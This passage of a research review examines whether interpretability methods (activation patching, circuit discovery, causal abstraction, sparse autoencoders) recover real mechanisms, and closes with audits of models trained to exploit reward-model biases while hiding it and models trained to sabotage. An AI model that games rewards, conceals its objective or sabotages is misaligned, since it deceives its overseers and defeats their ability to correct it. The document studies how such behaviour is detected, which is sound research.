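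The input 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1). Patching from the input 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for the input 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

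Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found little role for that layer. Patching along this direction reduced the logit gap by 46.7%. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 internal units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the gap. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

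For comparison, they trained a second direction, this time in the running total that all components add to. Patching along it reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. Patching the entire vector reduced the gap by 123.6%. These results suggest that the network carries the information in the second direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Five of the paper's seven authors had helped develop the method for training such directions. They argued that real representations often include parts that later layers ignore, so removing those parts can make a good direction fail the test. In the three-unit network, they applied the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching from 5 into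 1 then gave 1.8 instead of 5.

In this calculation, Wu and colleagues left the remaining vector at its shortened length, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to that length makes the patch give 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in the network affects its output. So with or without rescaling, the toy network doesn't show that the test can tell good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

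The dispute about GPT-2 small is partly about the metric. The 46.7% reduction in the logit gap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the gap by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently halves the gap is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

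Wu and colleagues' results match the earlier ones on where the information is. Their trained direction changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the running total and 4% in the MLP layer. So both groups have evidence against the MLP layer as the main location, but they disagree about what to call a patch that works there anyway. The effect of a trained patch isn't enough to locate a feature without the whole-layer and random-weight comparisons.

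### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. It used four tasks in ordinary language models, including the Mary and John task, and ten from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known circuits.

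The comparison included only circuits of equal size, because larger ones have an obvious advantage. Faithfulness meant how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The test of which circuit was really better was how often each gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, or, on the year task, how often it gave a valid answer. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on this second measure.

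In one experiment, researchers made circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for others. Scoring with resampled replacements misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. No search algorithm was involved, so these errors came from the scoring.

They then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, where the loss is the average difference on the second measure among misranked pairs:

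| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Loss (points) | Misranked, zeros | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

On InterpBench, misranking rates with resampled values ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for Edge-SP, with average losses below 0.4 points. Two other faithfulness metrics had similar error rates on the language-model tasks, and sometimes all three ranked the worse circuit higher.

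Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement signals, not because it does what the network normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring the original signals on up to 50 combinations of connections outside the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination reversed the error on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

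This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the rankings, but weaker evidence that distortion explains misranking in general, because the search had many chances to succeed and the restored signals may contribute something the circuit cannot. It would also help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

A more basic problem is that the second measure is itself an intervention score. Geng and colleagues obtained the circuits' answers by resampling everything outside the circuits, so a "better" circuit is one that does better under resampling. In the resampling columns, both measures use the same kind of intervention and differ only in the prompts and in what they count. The losses in those columns are also small. With one answer per prompt and three replacement sources, 0.87 to 1.96 points is roughly three to six answers out of 300.

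The errors with zeros are harder to dismiss because losses reach 11.75 points for discovered circuits and average 25.5 points for the edited circuits on the year task. But a researcher who prefers zeros could treat that score as the standard and call the resampling ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues accept that their measure concerns behaviour and that a circuit could match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. Their experiments show that reasonable intervention scores often rank circuits differently, but they don't show which score is closest to the truth.

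A score may also poorly predict what happens when someone uses the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared faithfulness with how well a model kept an ability after pruning, which permanently deletes components. Higher patching-based faithfulness went with more retained ability on some tasks and less on others, and in one setting the more faithful circuits did significantly worse. For quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, an ablation-based score did predict how much ability remained.

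## Could a different explanation pass the same tests?

A perfect score on an intervention test would identify a network's mechanism only if no other explanation could also score perfectly. Researchers usually can't tell whether such a rival exists, because even a small language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, though they can test every circuit in a tiny network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

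In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on logic functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. They then enumerated the candidate explanations. The forum post *how far can observation take us* describes an exhaustive search of this kind on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. This network has 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to test.

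Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy in an XOR network. These circuits are different subsets of the same network and can overlap, so the count doesn't show how many different mechanisms there are.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activations on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.5. If everything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only values above 1 count, it computes AND. The activations alone give no reason to prefer either cutoff, and the number of possible combinations multiplies across neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total. This total counts circuit-reading pairs, so it doesn't mean that the network could be running 45,543 different algorithms.

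Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true. For two hand-picked algorithms, the researchers found 159 minimal mappings that passed their test perfectly. A mapping specifies which part of the network stands for each of the algorithm's variables. These mappings therefore differ mostly in where they place an algorithm rather than in which algorithm they place, though a longer list of algorithms might have produced more matches.

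The forum post argues that a method that fails in this setting, the easiest possible one, can't be trusted on a frontier model. But a candidate has to be right on only XOR's four inputs, and a richer task would rule out more candidates. A larger network would allow more, because every connection that never affects the answer doubles the number of perfect circuits, unless researchers require circuits to be minimal.

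### Causal abstraction and its accuracy measure

Looking for an algorithm in a network requires a standard for deciding when the network runs it. The usual one is causal abstraction, a formal relation in which an algorithm and a network respond in matching ways to matching interventions. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

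τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i in an agreed set. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this into a general theory for interpretability, partly to keep researchers from telling stories unconnected to a model's internals.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. Two squares and two circles match, because both pairs show sameness. One algorithm for the task computes

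B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. In a simplified version of their example, each x is 0 or 1 and a network's first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Later layers output "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. The units h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁, because both are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂.

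An interchange intervention tests this claim. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces the activations of one variable's units with their values from a run on a source input, and makes the same replacement in the algorithm. For example, in the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair differs. Giving B₁ its source value makes both pairs count as different, so the algorithm now answers "yes". In the network, h₁ and h₂ change from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Both sums then equal 1, and the network also answers "yes".

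Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps where the two agree:

IIA = (swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (swaps tried)

Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. The measure is stricter than checking whether a patch changes the output, because it checks for the specific answer the algorithm predicts for each swap.

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as this example. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task in which researchers could find no groups of neurons that played the roles of B₁ and B₂. They found the variables only after rotating the activation space. Such a rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the new coordinates, then uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. A method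 called distributed alignment search trains φ so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfectly matching responses to interventions don't show where in the network each variable is represented. This is consistent with the 159 mappings in the XOR network.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated φ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit the test is empty, given five assumptions:

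- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map with perfect IIA, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. Roughly, each input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough φ can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself, even though the explanation attributes that computation to the network. After the swap, φ⁻¹ returns activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

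The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but they cite evidence that language models can still produce every output in practice.

They then trained real maps, using invertible neural networks for φ. On the task with two pairs, a linear map was much worse at finding the algorithm's two comparisons in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. A nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so where the comparisons appeared to be depended on the map. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

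On the Mary and John task, Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps could perfectly align a simple algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The random models can't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task.

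Later in training, simpler maps could score well. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

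Even when a theorem proves that a map exists, researchers may not be able to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object into its variable. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every map they tried, and they suspect that the maps were too small. The nonlinear maps also failed on the Mary and John task when the test sentences used names absent from training. They had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem.

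### Restricting the map

Philosophers had already made a version of this argument. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that computation is trivial to find in physical systems if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. The usual reply was that the mapping must also preserve causes and counterfactuals. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the argument, because its mappings satisfy those causal requirements too.

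They accept that the strange maps show the network implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use one to control the network's answers in the way the algorithm predicts. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, for example when the prompt gave a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

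Many researchers therefore allow only linear maps. A linear map can do little computation of its own, and later layers can easily use any information it can extract. But it may miss information that a network stores in another form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using theories of word structure and speech sounds to decide in advance which maps are acceptable.

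Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are". No competent English model follows this rule. Suppose one direction in the activations records the subject's gender, with −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine, and never affects the verb. Another direction controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". "The man" then gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the direction halfway between the gender and verb directions adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". A researcher could conclude that gender controls the verb, although the patch itself created the connection.

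This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model normally uses the second direction. Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can join two such directions whenever the first separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second controls the output. In Pythia-1B, they made the absurd rule work with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates.

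The same kind of map produced a result that is more tempting to accept in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could find this variable, although rotations alone could not.

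Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map found. The model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing two random dimensions. The drop is slightly larger than random removal usually causes, and other components may have compensated, so the test doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions. A stronger objection to the map is that the researchers could train similar ones that used the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

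### Different latents from different seeds

Researchers usually train one sparse autoencoder and study its latents, but a second run can produce a different set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two runs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

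Two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older designs that penalise the size of the coefficients were more consistent across runs than TopK.

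Many of the latents that appeared in only one run looked meaningful. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no close counterpart in the other run. Its description still scored 0.865 on detection. A good description therefore doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's basic units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

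Gerasimov and colleagues' figure of about 75% for GPT-2 isn't directly comparable because they compared only decoder directions, allowed several latents to match the same one, and used a smaller dictionary.

The latents that almost never reappeared mostly responded to superficial patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words. Individually they differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. In the same way, two different pairs of axes can describe the same sheet of paper equally well. In artificial data with known features confined to a small number of dimensions, autoencoders also found the right region but not the individual features.

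The runs therefore differ partly in how they divide a region that they all found. The instability is less worrying for that reason, but it still undermines any claim that depends on a particular unstable latent.

### Different circuits from different samples

Circuits can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains why by treating circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample. Each component e has an importance S(e, x) on each prompt x, and researchers average over n prompts:

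Ŝ(e) = (S(e, x₁) + … + S(e, xₙ)) / n

Researchers then keep the components that pass a selection rule, such as a cutoff. If many components score close to the cutoff, a small change in the averages changes which ones are kept. The paper notes that researchers seldom report this uncertainty.

A common measure of stability is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an index of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

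*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) used this measure on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Earlier work had found that EAP-IG, one of the gradient-based methods that Geng and colleagues tested, returns significantly different circuits when researchers resample the prompts. A new method called CEAP was at least as stable as EAP-IG, and usually more stable, with circuits that were about as faithful. Some of the variation therefore came from the discovery method rather than the model.

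Different sentence templates have activated distinct circuits for the same task. Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the variation between templates and only gives a more precise estimate of a mixture of circuits. Repeating the search on new prompts from one template, then on prompts from another, helps separate these two sources of variation. Neither check would detect an alternative circuit that the search method consistently misses.

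### Two accounts of group multiplication

Sometimes the competing explanations come from different research teams. In the best-documented case, the teams trained small networks with a single hidden layer to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. Given two of these, the network has to output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs.

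*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argued that the networks use matrices. Each permutation can be written as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies them in its hidden layer and converts the product back into a permutation. The paper offered four lines of evidence for this.

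*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the setup for five and six objects but came to different conclusions. It argued that the networks rely on cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that move object 1 to position 3. Both papers passed peer review, as Lan and colleagues note, and both seemed credible.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both papers had missed. In the main example with five objects, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. Multiplying these vectors by a permutation's matrix shuffles them. A neuron's input from a permutation depends on where the matrix sends one particular vector, so it can take at most five values, each shared by a set of 24 permutations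 called a coset. Two teams can therefore interpret the same neuron differently, as part of a matrix calculation or as a coset detector.

However, the two accounts were not just translations of each other. Wu and colleagues tried to turn each explanation into a guarantee of the network's accuracy. They got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects. This strongly supports their explanation for those networks, but more than half lack such a strong guarantee.

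### When rival explanations are a problem

The permutation dispute suggests that some rival explanations will turn out to be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a formal test for this. The test treats two interpretations as equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent, which it estimates by comparing the models' internal representations. Such a test could sort thousands of nominally different explanations into a few distinct groups.

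Competing mappings can also be correct at the same time, because a network may compute the same variable in several places, as the Mary and John circuit does with its backup heads. But this can't explain the perfect alignments with random language models, since those models have no mechanism for the task.

Additional criteria can rule out those cases. The maps for random models failed on new names, and Sutter and colleagues' removal test cast doubt on the carry variable. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. A preference for simple explanations would rule out more, though training doesn't necessarily produce the mechanism that people find simplest.

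Researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a model. If ten circuits all predict the effect of an edit correctly, an engineer can use any of them. Geiger and colleagues similarly judge an explanation by the purpose it serves. The case for uniqueness is stronger when someone wants to check that a model will never lie, a use that Paulo and Belrose mention as one of the original hopes for sparse autoencoders. That check would need a complete account of the model, and two dictionaries that share 30% of their latents can't both be complete lists of its basic features.

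How well an explanation appears to predict a model also depends on which inputs researchers have tested. The forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes an algorithm that abstracts a model on n inputs, and a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but gives a different answer on one more. The algorithm fits both models equally well on the first n inputs, but it is wrong about the second model on the new one. An auditor worried about rare inputs would have to find inputs where the explanations that passed the earlier tests predict different answers, then run the model on them.

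## Does the method recover an answer that is already known?

Researchers don't know which of several rival explanations of an ordinary language model is right, so they also test their methods on systems whose workings are already known. One such system was Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had 3,200 known directions. Researchers call an independently known answer ground truth and use it to count a method's mistakes directly.

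### Neuroscience tools on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard methods for analysing brain data on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using a few registers and an arithmetic unit, and starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards a description like this. Their simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

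They first disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, even though they belonged to general-purpose parts such as adders. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this test that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods also gave results that were partly correct and partly misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to it. Granger causality, which tests whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results). But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other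 direction, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

Disabling a transistor is much like ablating a neuron, and recording how a transistor responds to brightness is much like listing the texts that activate a latent. Many of the results were true of the chip, but they described parts without showing how the parts combine into a computation. The games made this worse because each one uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability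 researchers can come closer to this by choosing narrow tasks, such as the one with Mary and John.

Jonas and Kording did not score the methods numerically. They compared the results with what electrical engineering students learn and judged them inadequate, so their study can't be used to rank two methods that both fall short. Later tests on neural networks can rank such methods.

### Networks built around a known program

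*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer came from a program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One instruction marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, which an MLP can do. The next averages the marks up to the current position, which a head can do by attending equally to those positions. For the input "xax", the marks are 1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. Because the compiler sets the weights, researchers know what each component computes.

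Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. A method could find the circuit in a compiled network by looking for nonzero weights, but this would be useless on a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to carry out known circuits. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. For each network, the researchers chose which component should hold each of the program's variables, then trained the network towards three goals:

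- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- Swapping a chosen component's activation for its value on another input has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program.
- Swapping the activation of any other component has no effect.

Gupta and colleagues added the third goal to an existing method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. Suppose a network with three components should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. The other two might add x and −x, which cancel out, so the answers are right and swapping the chosen component works as it should. But swapping only one of the others changes the output, so the supposed circuit is incomplete. In the tests, networks trained without the third goal did have influential components outside their circuits.

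Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare circuit-finding methods. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of EAP-IG. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and the simpler version of subnetwork probing.

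The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, so the small gradients could explain their poor scores. ACDC intervenes on connections, which resembles the swaps used in training.

Even the known answers are slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement. The same caveat applies to the InterpBench circuits that Geng and colleagues used to measure misranking.

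The training also fails for many programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs, but 21 of the resulting networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. That left eight, so a benchmark of this kind favours algorithms that a small network learns easily in a prescribed layout.

InterpBench networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, but each one performs a single small task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large language models. This is reasonable for most failures, but a method could fail because of the networks' small gradients and still work on a model without them. Success is harder to extrapolate because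 a large model runs many circuits in the same space.

### Modular addition

Researchers have worked out how some small networks perform tasks they learned through ordinary training. The standard example is addition modulo a number p, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. With p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task and found that it represents numbers as angles.

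Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using the formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The wrapping needs no extra step, because adding p to a number turns its angle through k full circles. With k = 1 and p = 113, the answers on either side of the right one still score 0.998. With k = 40, those two answers score −0.61, but other wrong answers score close to 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all of them.

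This account is a less independent standard than a compiled program because people arrived at it by interpreting the network. The networks that multiply permutations show the danger, since two peer-reviewed explanations of them disagreed. Palumbo and colleagues, in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), proposed a set of axioms for checking such an account. They divide the network into consecutive components and the explanation into matching steps. One function translates activations into the explanation's variables, and another translates them back. Four of the conditions must hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

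- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps from the start, the explanation's values match the network's translated activations.
- Component equivalence: each step matches its component when both start from the same point in a real run.
- Prefix replaceability: if the explanation replaces the network up to some point, the remaining components still produce the same output.
- Component replaceability: the same is true if the explanation replaces only one component.

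In the modular addition network, a researcher could calculate cos(w(a + b)) from the formula and compare it with the value translated from the activations. The researcher could then write the calculated value back into the network and see whether the answer stays the same.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of three steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 6%. Palumbo and colleagues also criticise interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure for causal abstraction, because it doesn't directly compare the internal values. They consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The translation functions also need limits on their complexity, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough function can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the model.

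With p = 113 there are only 12,769 input pairs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them, which they can't do for a language model.

### A model with a hidden objective

To test methods on full-sized language models, researchers use model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property. This ground truth is weaker because the researchers know how the model behaves and what they trained it on, but not which internal parts are responsible for the behavior.

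The best-known case is an audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the audited model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in detail. The model's training began with documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

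Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API and did not find the objective.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find latents that were active when the model was apparently considering its objective. They also had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. But the losing team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the training data. Anyone who searched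 that data for "reward model" could find the invented study without looking inside the network.

Later experiments tried to separate the two. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers gave the same task to AI agents, which they could run many times. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data. They report that the agents succeeded with such an autoencoder but failed with one that had never processed those documents.

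Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. Agents that used it could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not help. These results are the audit's best evidence that a tool can succeed by reading the model's internals.

This test has some weaknesses. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the planted documents, the search worked well by itself and the descriptions added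 nothing.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. Making the new model write the user's message no longer revealed the secret. In an autoencoder that had not processed the planted documents, they did find a latent that was active when the model exploited a bias. But they knew what they were looking for, and the latent was also active on text about chemistry and technology. They are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor.

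An audit should also include models with nothing to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent examined two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs were not trained in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

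### Many planted behaviours at once

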